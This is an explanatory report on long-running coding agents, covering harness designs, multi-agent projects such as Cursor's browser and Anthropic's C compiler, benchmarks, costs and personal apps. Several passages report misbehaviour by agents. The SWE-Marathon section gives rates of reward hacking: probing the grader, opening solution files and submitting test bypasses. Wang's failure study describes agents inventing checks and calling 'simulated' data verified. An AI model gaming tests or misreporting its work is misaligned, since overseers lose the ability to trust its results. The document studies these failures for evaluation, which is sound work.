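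| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench score | FrontierSWE win rate | ProgramBench tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 44% → 71% | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 25% → 44% | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 35% → 64% | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The mean relative gain was 52.25% across nine results, which ranged from 10% for Codex on ProgramBench to 83% for Pi on FrontierSWE. FrontierSWE scores measure the chance of beating another tested configuration on the same task, not the share of tasks solved.

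Some of the gain came from working longer. When Yan and colleagues told ordinary Codex to continue for a second and third pass, its GameCraft-Bench score rose from 49.6 to 58.2, about 40% of the improvement Harness-of-Harness achieved in three cycles. The rest of that improvement does not seem to come from using more tokens, because two Harness-of-Harness cycles scored 64.8 with 5.7 million tokens per task, while three ordinary passes used 6.3 million.

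The system scored 71.5 after three cycles, and removing parts of it lowered that score. The score fell to 63.4 when the planner could not revise its first plan, and to 65.2 when the planner did not receive the test reports. When the developer had to start from an empty project each time, the score fell to 63.7 and the token count rose by about a third. Carrying the software forward therefore accounts for only part of the benefit.

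More cycles continued to help, though not every time. In a separate comparison among Codex's own versions on FrontierSWE, the win rate rose from 39% after three cycles to 76% after nine, then fell to 73% after ten.

For a longer test, the team had the system make *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter, from a written list of requirements. The player has five minutes to capture two control points and defuse a bomb while facing 18 enemies. The agents used Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol and had tools for controlling the game engine and for finding or generating images, video and 3D models. They worked for several days and completed more than 70 cycles. People stepped in only to restore network or model access, so the run was close to strictly unattended.

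The system produced a playable game with a story, working combat and sound. After 70 cycles, it had recorded 81 problems and closed 65 of them. It reopened 17 after later changes broke something that had already passed. Without repeated testing, many of those would probably have gone unnoticed. But the counts come from the system's own tester, so they leave out anything it missed.

### Keeping only what an auditor has confirmed

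LongHorizon-Harness, from Alibaba, sets stricter limits on what carries over. Its manager keeps a record of requirements, files and facts, and sets one subtask at a time, but cannot see or operate the computer. An executor starts the subtask with an empty context window and has at most 30 minutes to complete it. An auditor then inspects the result but cannot change it. The harness discards the executor's conversation, and the manager marks an item complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it.

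In one benchmark task, an agent in ordinary Claude Code noticed that a dialog box in Wireshark, a network analysis program, was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager recorded the failure and which evidence was still missing, and later executors went straight to that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

Ma and colleagues raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed on WeaveBench, which mixes command-line and graphical work, from 51.8% to 80.7%. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, but its scores on several groups of short analytical tasks improved little or fell. An auditor that can reject wrong answers still can't give the model abilities it lacks.

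### Where errors enter, and what could catch them

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, often well before anything visibly went wrong. Of these mistakes, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts, results or checks.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

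In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. By the arithmetic above, checks like these, which detect mistakes but don't lead to repairs, improve the odds very little.

Wang and colleagues also judged which remedies could have reached each mistake. More than one could apply to the same run.

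| Remedy | Share of the 95 runs |
| --- | --- |
| A separate judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 43% |
| Rules for stopping or changing course when work stalls | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Commits, though useful for undoing bad code, do not help with a bad plan. The evaluator and the sprint contracts in Anthropic's harness correspond to the two remedies at the top of the table.

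The percentages are a Claude model's judgments about what might have worked, because nobody reran the tasks with the remedies in place. People did not systematically check those judgments. For 88 of the runs, people had already labeled the decisive mistake, and the model's answer was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. Most runs involved answering questions, not writing software, which may be why tests rank so low. But Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error also tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

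The harness can also fail. In 25 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A person who returned after several days and read only that answer would see no sign of the crash.

### Whether better models need less harness

Some parts of a harness compensate for weaknesses that later models do not have. Anthropic built context resets because Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without having its work divided into sprints. The planner remained useful, because without it the builder started coding immediately and made an app with fewer features.

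In Rajasekaran's experience, the evaluator is worth paying for when the work is at the edge of the model's abilities, but wastes money when the model can do the work reliably alone. Each new model can do more alone, but people then ask for harder things.

Results from LongHorizon-Harness fit this view. On 17 game-related tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81. Scores fell slightly on the three tasks where Opus had scored above 0.95 without the harness, but rose from 0.36 to 0.94 on a card game. The harness cut Opus's token use by about a third but more than tripled token use for the weaker Qwen model, which needed more rounds of repair.

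Switching between ready-made harnesses usually matters less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The share of tasks each model solved varied by at most eight percentage points across harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness was consistently best across seven models. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other harnesses, apparently because it did not continue responses that had been cut off. With another model, on a different set of tasks, it scored 14 points above one of those harnesses. The choice of harness still has some effect on newer models. In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol scored about five points higher in Claude Code than in OpenAI's own Codex, mainly because the games it made in Claude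 Code included more of the required features.

These comparisons mostly replace one inner loop with another. Harness-of-Harness and LongHorizon-Harness keep the inner loop unchanged and add planning and independent checks around it, which probably explains their larger gains on long tasks. Their published tests use models up to GPT-5.6, so the gains may be smaller with the strongest models of late 2026.

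The only sure way to find out which parts a new model still needs is to remove them and see what happens. Rajasekaran first cut many parts at once, but could not match the original results or tell which cut caused the shortfall. Removing one part at a time worked better, but each trial required another run of several hours.

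## Large programs that agents have built over days or weeks

Harness-of-Harness ran one agent at a time to build its shooter game, but other projects have run many agents on the same program at once. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that hundreds of agents wrote in January 2026 at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In February, 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler for the programming language C, as Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In the autumn, people and agents began publishing the Craft suite, twelve open-source apps meant to compete with products such as Photoshop and Excel. Malo and colleagues measured the suite's progress from public records.

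| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Craft suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Hundreds at once | 16 | Unpublished number, with many human contributors |
| Duration | Close to a week | Two weeks | 12 days of public history |
| Code | Over 1 million lines | About 100,000 lines | About 2.6 million lines |
| Cost | Unpublished | Just under $20,000 | Unpublished |
| Result | Experimental page renderer | Builds Linux for three types of processor, with some help from an existing compiler | Nine apps in alpha, three in pre-alpha |

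### Cursor's browser

Lin wanted to see how far agents could get by themselves on projects that normally take a human team months. Lin told Willison in an interview that the work began with single agents and became an official research project, with more resources, once it offered a way to test many agents working together. The agents wrote a rendering engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into the picture on the screen.

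Lin reports that new agents could still navigate the code after it had grown to a thousand files, and that hundreds of them made changes with few conflicts. Some agents ran for far too long. The team had to restart agents regularly because they drifted from the goal or focused too narrowly on one part of it.

People chose the goal, designed the agents' roles and wrote their instructions. The instructions took a lot of experimenting, and Lin thinks they mattered more than the harness or the model. The model still made a difference. GPT-5.2 kept to its task over long stretches, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Lin doesn't say how many times anyone stepped in during the week.

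emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) soon objected that Cursor had offered no working commit, build instructions or reproducible demo. The critic thought that a browser should at least compile and load a basic web page, even if it couldn't rival Chrome. Lin replied, in the interview with Willison, that Cursor built the browser to observe how the agents behaved, and never meant it to compete with Chrome or even to be usable. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but it doesn't answer the complaint about whether outsiders could check the result.

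The critic then tried the same task with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that after three days the agent had written 20,000 lines of code that could display web pages. It used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison tried the program on a real blog and called the result "really impressive". Cursor's agents had written about 1.6 million lines by then, or 80 times as much.

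The two browsers have not gone through a common test, and their line counts don't show which is better. The critic also steered the single agent, so it had help that Cursor's agents may not have had. Even so, a basic renderer doesn't need hundreds of agents. Willison had been excited about the Cursor project because it looked like the first real case of a swarm of agents doing something that could not be done another way. After the critic's browser appeared, Willison told a Hacker News commenter that a compelling example of this was still missing.

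Lin also describes two experiments on Cursor's own products. In one, agents spent more than three weeks moving the editor's code from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful human review. In the other, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster. This job was much smaller than the browser project, but it is better evidence of useful work because Cursor merged the code into a product it was about to release.

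### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini had used the same compiler project to test each model in the Claude 4 series. Early versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The February attempt used Opus 4.6.

Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust, with no outside libraries, that could replace the widely used compiler GCC and compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified parts of the design but not how to carry them out. Each agent ran in a Ralph loop, the simple restart script from the previous section, inside a container without internet access. The loop had no stopping condition, but one agent ended it by accident when it shut down every copy of the program that was running the script.

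After nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler could build a version of Linux that starts up on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game *Doom*. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

The agents' compiler could not fully replace GCC. It failed to compile some programs, and even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration. Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on x86 processors. The agents' compiler produced a version that took up more than 60 kilobytes, exceeding Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler calls GCC for this step,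 which Carlini describes as cheating.

Carlini tried hard to fix these shortcomings but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking code that already worked. The compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Carlini wrote almost none of the compiler but did a lot of other work, most of it on tests. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. When agents began to break existing features late in the project, he set up automatic checks on every commit. He also adapted the tests for agents. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and wrote the rest to a file. Agents are poor at tracking time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different sample, which stayed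 the same between runs so that the agent could notice when it had broken something.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang. Lattner was generally impressed. He sees the project as evidence that AI can automate implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important. He also sees it as evidence that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming work for AI. A C compiler is a good example of such work, since people have been writing them for decades.

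Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation", which normally means that the writers had not seen the code they were imitating. The agents could not look anything up during the work, but GCC and other C compilers are open source, and the model may well have learned from them in training. Carlini says the code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write, and that the aim was to find out what models can barely do. Carlini also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is finished.

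### The Craft suite

The Craft suite had a broader goal than either of the earlier projects. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its developers created public repositories for twelve apps. Their targets were seven Adobe products, Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the design program AutoCAD, and the music-recording program Pro Tools. In 12 days the project gained 11,760 commits, about one every 90 seconds, and reached 2,633,601 lines of Rust. Some commits are older than their repositories, so part of the work began before it was public.

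At least 61% of the commits list an AI system as co-author, most often Claude Opus 5.5. The true share is probably higher, since this credit is optional. Each app has an instruction file that tells agents to work autonomously and to ask a person only about licences, publication, or secrets such as passwords.

People did much more in this project than give the first instruction. Malo and colleagues counted 2,075 people outside the project who reported problems or asked for features, and 876 who proposed changes to the code. Some of these people may have used agents of their own. The project was a busy public collaboration, so its 12-day length is weak evidence of how long any agent worked without help.

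In their roadmaps, the developers rated the apps' readiness for real work at a median of 50%. Press coverage was mostly mixed or sceptical. Reporters pointed to missing features, heavy memory use and unresolved legal questions about the developers' claim that this, too, was clean-room work. People downloaded the project's files more than four million times, but that figure includes automatic updates, so it is not a count of users.

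The code contains 30,928 test functions, about one for every 85 lines. Agents probably wrote many of them, so the tests may share the code's mistakes. The share of automatic checks that passed also varied a lot between apps. Malo and colleagues conclude that the suite shows how fast agents and contributors can produce a large body of code, but not how fast they can produce a dependable product.

### How many agents share one project

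Two agents working on the same program can overwrite each other's changes or waste time on the same bug. To avoid this, Cursor first gave all agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a **lock**, which gives one agent exclusive access until that agent releases the lock.

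Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some crashed while holding a lock, tried to take one they already had, or changed the file without taking one. Even when the locks worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three.

Cursor then let every agent read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This method, called optimistic concurrency control, was simpler and more reliable. But with no agent in charge, all the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, so the project could go on for a long time without progress.

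The third design, which Cursor used for the browser, gave agents different jobs:

- **Planners** explore the code and create tasks. A planner can start further planners for particular areas.
- **Workers** each take one task, finish it and add their changes to the shared code. They do not coordinate with each other.
- **A judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. The next cycle begins with fresh agents.

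Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and combine the workers' changes, but removed it because it slowed the other agents down. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Carlini's project had no planner or judge, and its locks worked. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the project, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second one choose another. Locks probably caused less trouble than they did at Cursor because Carlini had far fewer agents and each lock covered only one task, so an agent that found a task taken could move on instead of waiting.

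Both projects combined the agents' work through version control. In Carlini's project, each agent had its own copy of the code. When an agent finished a task, it fetched the other agents' latest changes, merged them with its own, sent the result to the shared copy and deleted its lock. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

Git reports a conflict only when two changes overlap in the text of a file. It does not detect when a change in one file breaks something in another, which is one reason the automatic checks on every commit were so important. Some agents also had jobs that covered the whole program. One merged duplicate code, because agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

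More agents help only if there are enough separate problems to solve. While the compiler was failing hundreds of independent tests, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the fault involved at least one of them, and the test could switch some back to GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different set of files. Some failures appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, so Carlini needed another method to find such pairs.

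### Why these targets suited agents

The GCC method was possible only because a correct compiler already existed, and most new software has no comparable **reference program**. Such a program can produce the right output for any input, so nobody has to work out the outputs in advance.

The compiler project also benefited from C's detailed specification, which settles most questions about what a compiler should do. Other people had spent years writing tests for C compilers, including the GCC "torture" suite, so the agents did not have to judge their work by tests they had invented. Carlini thought the checks had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

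Lin chose a browser for similar reasons. Web standards specify how a page should look, and a person can see at a glance whether it looks right. But judging a page by eye is a weaker check than comparing outputs exactly.

The Craft apps also had existing products to imitate, but it's much harder to check automatically whether a photo editor works well than whether a compiled program gives the right answer. The results fit this difference, since the compiler had the strongest checks and also has the best evidence that it works. But there were only three projects, and they used different models, so this isn't enough to conclude that the checks explain the results.

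### SWE-Marathon

People usually hear about projects like these because they produced something impressive. Malo and colleagues chose the Craft suite because it was unusually fast and visible. A company whose agents produced nothing useful in a week might not publish that. Benchmarks avoid this problem by counting every attempt.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 large tasks, several of which closely resemble the cases above. One is to write a C compiler in Rust that matches GCC on 896 tests. Others are to build a spreadsheet like Excel, build a chat service like Slack, and rewrite the server-management system Kubernetes in another language. The team estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. The agents had time limits of two to ten hours but were not told what the limits were.

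Most tasks came with some tests the agent could use while it worked, but the result depended on stricter hidden tests. For some of the apps, a second agent also tried out the finished program on screen, and the app had to pass both stages.

The team tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 attempts in total. No combination solved more than 30%. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, but a few much larger ones, the largest of which used 877 million, raised the average to 27.2 million.

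Longer attempts did not succeed more often. Within each task, the 20% of attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the 20% that used the most. Some agents repeated themselves, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

A closer look at part of the results gave 526 failures that Desai and colleagues could attribute to the agent.

| Type of failure | Share |
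| --- | --- |
| The code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent did not check its work properly | 4.0% |

Weak checking contributed to more failures than the last row shows. In 524 of the 526 failures, better testing by the agent might have revealed the fault before it handed in the work. The many timeouts also suggest that some agents would have done better with more time. Carlini's 16 agents had two weeks to build their compiler, far longer than any agent in SWE-Marathon.

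In 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as probing the program that would grade it or opening a file that contained the solution. In 10.2%, it submitted work that included a way around the tests. None of these 132 submissions passed. The audit can find only cheating that leaves traces, so the true rates may be higher.

GPT-5.5 handed in such work in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Before accepting a task, SWE-Marathon had an agent try to cheat on it, and then fixed the loopholes the agent found. Few people do this for their own projects, so cheating that failed in SWE-Marathon might succeed elsewhere.

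### MirrorCode

Agents do much better when they have a reference program to work from. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and use some of the tests. The 25 programs include small Unix tools, programming language interpreters, and software for biology, cryptography and compression.

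The new program must match the original's output exactly in every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of known answers. Epoch AI explains that scoring takes place in a separate sandbox without the original program, so an agent can't secretly use it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have reached about 30%. All the models tested could handle the small programs, but none solved any of the largest. The pass mark was strict, and failed attempts usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits,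 so its scores are not comparable with these.

In April, METR and Epoch AI released preliminary results from *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), which presented them as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The best example is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best recreations passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they narrowly failed under the benchmark's rule.

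In the longest run, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The run lasted more than 30 times as long as the gotree run but accomplished less. It presumably failed, since no model had solved any of the large tasks at launch.

The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents succeeded on some programs that the models did not seem to have memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of the results, but it may have improved them.

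Agents scored higher on MirrorCode than on SWE-Marathon, but MirrorCode gave them much more time and a perfect reference to compare with, and its launch results included small programs. The higher scores therefore do not mean that MirrorCode uses easier programs. Both sets of results predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

A program that stays in use also has to keep working as it is changed, which was a problem for the compiler. Snorkel AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI, has a benchmark in which agents extend the same program through a series of checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. On its strictest measure, leading agents from the second half of 2026 solved 14% to 16% of the checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest on that measure, met the core requirements at 69% of them. Even for newer models,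 getting the main features to work is much easier than getting everything right as a program grows.

### What a run of several days costs

Several runs have a published price, and dividing it by the hours worked gives a rough hourly rate for one agent. The table also includes Asana's test migration and the music program that Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator made.

| Run | Agents | Time | Cost | Cost per agent-hour |
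| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | About $3.70 |
| 19-day MirrorCode run | 1 | 19 days | $2,600 | $5.70 |
| Asana's tests | Up to 4 | 2 weeks | About $12,000 | About $8.90 |
| gotree | 1 | 14 hours | $251 | $17.90 |
| Music program | 1 at a time | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 | $32.50 |

At these rates, an agent costs about $90 to $780 a day. The figures for the compiler and Asana assume that every agent worked around the clock, so the true hourly rates were probably higher. An agent waiting for a test or build uses no tokens, which may be why the longest runs have the lowest rates.

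When only a token count is available, the cost depends mostly on caching. In SWE-Marathon, about 99.5% of all tokens were input. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, a million input tokens cost $8, or $0.20 if cached, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives $40 per million for output. If *c* is the share of input that comes from the cache, a million tokens cost

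0.995 × (0.20*c* + 8(1 − *c*)) + 0.005 × 40 dollars.

This comes to $0.40 if all the input is cached, about $0.79 if 95% is, and $8.16 if none is. The next table applies these rates to published token counts. It leaves out any charge for filling the cache, and 95% is an assumed cache rate for a well-run harness.

| Amount of work | Tokens | All cached | 95% cached | None cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
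| Average SWE-Marathon attempt | 27.2 million | $11 | $21 | $222 |
| Largest SWE-Marathon attempt | 877 million | $350 | $690 | $7,200 |
| Token limit for one attempt on the MirrorCode leaderboard | 10 billion | $4,000 | $7,900 | $82,000 |
| Each trillion tokens at Cursor | 1 trillion | $400,000 | $790,000 | $8.2 million |

Cursor says its agents used "trillions" of tokens, so the same work would cost more than a million dollars at these prices, even with good caching. Cursor used other models and may have paid much less than the list price.

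Carlini paid nearly $20,000 for a compiler that took 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. Desai and colleagues list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for the two Opus models that followed. At those rates, the compiler's tokens would cost $13,500. The difference is probably cached input. The 2 billion seems to leave it out, because that count is only 14 times the output, while input in SWE-Marathon was almost 190 times the output. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost $21,600, again without cached input.

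A newer model may use more or fewer tokens than an older one for the same job, so its price per token doesn't reliably predict the total cost. On MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 for the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Failed attempts cost money too. If an average SWE-Marathon attempt costs $21 and 30% succeed, each solved task costs about $70, assuming the user can tell which attempts worked. None of these sums include people's time. The $20,000 for the compiler does not cover Carlini's work on the tests.

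## How people build and deploy their own apps through agents

**Personal software** is a program that someone makes for themselves, or for a small group they know, and does not sell. A family's app for listing what is in its cupboards, for example, only has to suit that family, while a C compiler has to handle programs its makers have never seen.

Personal software differs from a prototype, which its maker builds to try out an idea and expects to replace. People rely on personal software day to day, so it matters if the app loses their data. An internal company tool may have to work for staff who join long after its maker has left, and a product has to work for people its maker doesn't know.

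In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes building apps for other people and for himself. His first was a scheduling tool for academics, and he later realised that Claude's questions about its users had not replaced listening to them. Since then he has made a swimming log, a recipe box and a notes app for his own use. He already knew what he wanted from these, so skipping user research did no harm.

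### Situated software, home-cooked apps and vibe coding

People wrote software for small groups before coding agents existed. *Situated Software* (Shirky, 2004) describes small programs that Shirky's students at New York University wrote for each other. One let the 200 or so students in their department rate the professors. It collected more than 1,000 votes in 24 hours, although the same students had ignored a national website with far more features. Two other programs organised group purchases, in which some people might not pay. A public website would have needed deposits or a reputation system to handle this, but the students' programs only showed who owed money, because the buyers knew each other and would be embarrassed not to pay.

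Shirky also listed drawbacks. Such programs may break if the group grows, they tend not to last long, and whoever writes one ends up supporting its users. He expected far more people to be writing code by 2015, many of whom would not think of themselves as programmers.

The writer Robin Sloan made a messaging app for his family of four after the one they had been using shut down. Sloan (2020), in *An app can be a home-cooked meal*, compares this kind of programming to cooking at home, which people do for many reasons besides becoming a chef. His app has no login system because its users are known in advance. It took him about a week to make, roughly half of it spent on Apple's code signing, which verifies who made an app. In the app's first two years he added one feature, at his mother's request. Sloan (2025), in *Five years of home-cooked apps*, says he has come to value control most, since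 nobody else can redesign the app or fill it with advertising.

Sloan already knew how to program, but **vibe coding** requires less of the maker. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for telling a model what you want, accepting its changes and forgetting about the code. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) still uses it in this strict sense, "no looking at the code at all". Others use it more loosely. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever users describe an app in ordinary language and agents do all the implementation. The term covers any program made this way, including a company's product, while some personal apps, like Sloan's, are written by hand.

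Sloan wrote in 2020 that in a better world he would have built his app in a day. Waxman (2026), in *Software for One*, thinks this is now possible, though his own app took a week of evenings. A sleep consultant had sent his family a PDF of rules about naps and what to do when one fails. Waxman turned it into an app that he, his wife and their nanny share. It recalculates the day's schedule when a nap runs short.

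### One app, from request to daily use

A couple might want an app that lists what they own, with photos and an account for each partner. In *Every household management app I tried came up short*, Grush (2026) describes building a similar app for his family with Claude. It also covers chores and spending.

The couple begin by describing the app. Grush first listed his features in a spreadsheet. The agent can ask about anything the description leaves open, such as whether both people may delete items or whether the app must work in a cellar with no signal. It can suggest answers, but the couple have to choose, and if they stay vague the agent will guess. Blake (2026) found in *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project* that a lazy one-line request produced a plausible change that solved a slightly different problem.

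People also have to choose between a phone app and a web app. Grush started building an Android app with Claude Code, but it required a separate development program and a lot of manual work. After a few minutes with the first rough version, he saw how much was missing. He switched to a **progressive web app**, a website that a phone can install like an app. Claude generated the few extra files required, including one with the app's name and icon and one that lets it work offline.

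Before it writes much code, the agent needs a **data model**, a plan of the records the app will keep and how they relate. The inventory might have users, items and photos. If each item belongs to one user, the couple will have two separate lists. If items belong to a household with two members, both people can see and edit everything. They don't need to know about databases to make this choice, but it's much easier to make early, because once the app holds 400 items, changing the model means converting every record without losing any.

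The agent then writes the code and tries the app in a browser. It can sign in as one person, add a lamp with a photo, sign in as the other person and check that the lamp is there. In a training course for Claude Code, Anthropic suggests having a subagent run and test the app before the main agent reports back. In *Vibing fitness tracking*, Thelin (2026) had his agent write 151 tests for the browser side of his app, 218 for the server side, and more that operate the whole app.

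The couple still need to try it themselves. Blake's agents usually handled normal use correctly but made mistakes with time zones, empty screens and dropped connections, and the faulty code passed the tests the agents had written. Similar faults might appear in the inventory when the list is empty or a photo upload stops halfway.

At this point the records may exist only in the browser of one phone. Grush found it hard to share data between devices. He first added file export and import, then stuck an old tablet to the fridge so that everyone could use the same copy. Later he began experimenting with Firebase, Google's online database service. Supabase, a similar service, provides a database, user accounts and file storage. The agent writes the sign-in page and the commands that create the database tables, while the service stores the records and checks passwords. Photos go into file storage,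 and the database stores their locations.

Signing in identifies each user, but the app also needs rules about what each user may see and change. The agent writes these rules and the database enforces them. The couple can test them by creating a third account and checking that it shows none of their data. They also have to decide whether strangers can register.

The app's server connects to the database with a **secret key**, a long password meant for programs. The agent should write code that reads the key from the server's private settings, where the hosting service stores it. If the agent puts the key in the code that browsers download, any visitor can copy it, and some keys give access to the whole database. The couple normally have to open the accounts, agree to the charges and enter the key themselves.

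Next the app needs **hosting** on a computer that is always on and connected to the internet. GitHub can host apps that consist only of files for the visitor's browser, and Grush used it for his. An app with its own server program needs a host that can run that program. Thelin rents a server, where one program runs the app and another passes visitors' requests to it. Scheinfeldt uses the hosting company Railway. He set up the folders, the GitHub repository and the Railway containers, and Claude did everything else. A hosting company usually supplies a web address. If the couple want their own, they have to buy it, and the agent can tell them which settings to change.

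Version control protects the code, but the couple's records and photos need separate backups. The agent can write a script that copies them every night, and some hosting services make copies too. The couple decide where the copies go and how many days of entries they could accept losing, and they should restore one copy to check that it works. Backups are especially important if an agent can change the live database.

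To change the app later, the couple describe what they want and the agent edits the code, ideally on a test copy first. Grush has gone through many versions in months of almost daily use. But agents can have trouble building on their own work. Zhong and colleagues tested nine models from early 2026 or earlier. Seven did worse when they had to extend apps they had written themselves, and many more of their attempts failed completely.

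### App builders and general agents

The couple could use a general coding agent on their own computer or a hosted app builder, which combines an agent with much of the infrastructure an app needs.

| | Hosted app builder | General agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Replit, Lovable, Google AI Studio | Claude Code, Codex |
| Getting started | Open a web page and describe the app | Install the agent and create a project folder |
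| Database and sign-in | The builder usually supplies or connects them | The user picks a service and the agent sets it up |
| Hosting and address | The builder publishes the app | The user opens an account with a host or rents a server |
| Backups | Depend on the builder's service | The user arranges them, perhaps with a script from the agent |
| Kinds of program | Mostly web and phone apps | Almost anything that runs on a computer |

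An app builder removes many of the steps where someone who has never rented a server would get stuck, but the app still needs testing. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) follows one database app of medium complexity through repeated rounds of testing and repair. Google AI Studio, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, reported in every round that it had verified its code, yet it kept making mistakes in the design and the code. Based on this one app, the paper concludes that people who don't program can get a satisfactory app this way, even if they don't write in English, as long as they keep testing.

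General agents leave more of the setup to the user but can make a wider range of programs, including the smartwatch program described below. They also make it easier to move to another host, because the code is already on the user's computer. With a builder, the user first has to export the code and data.

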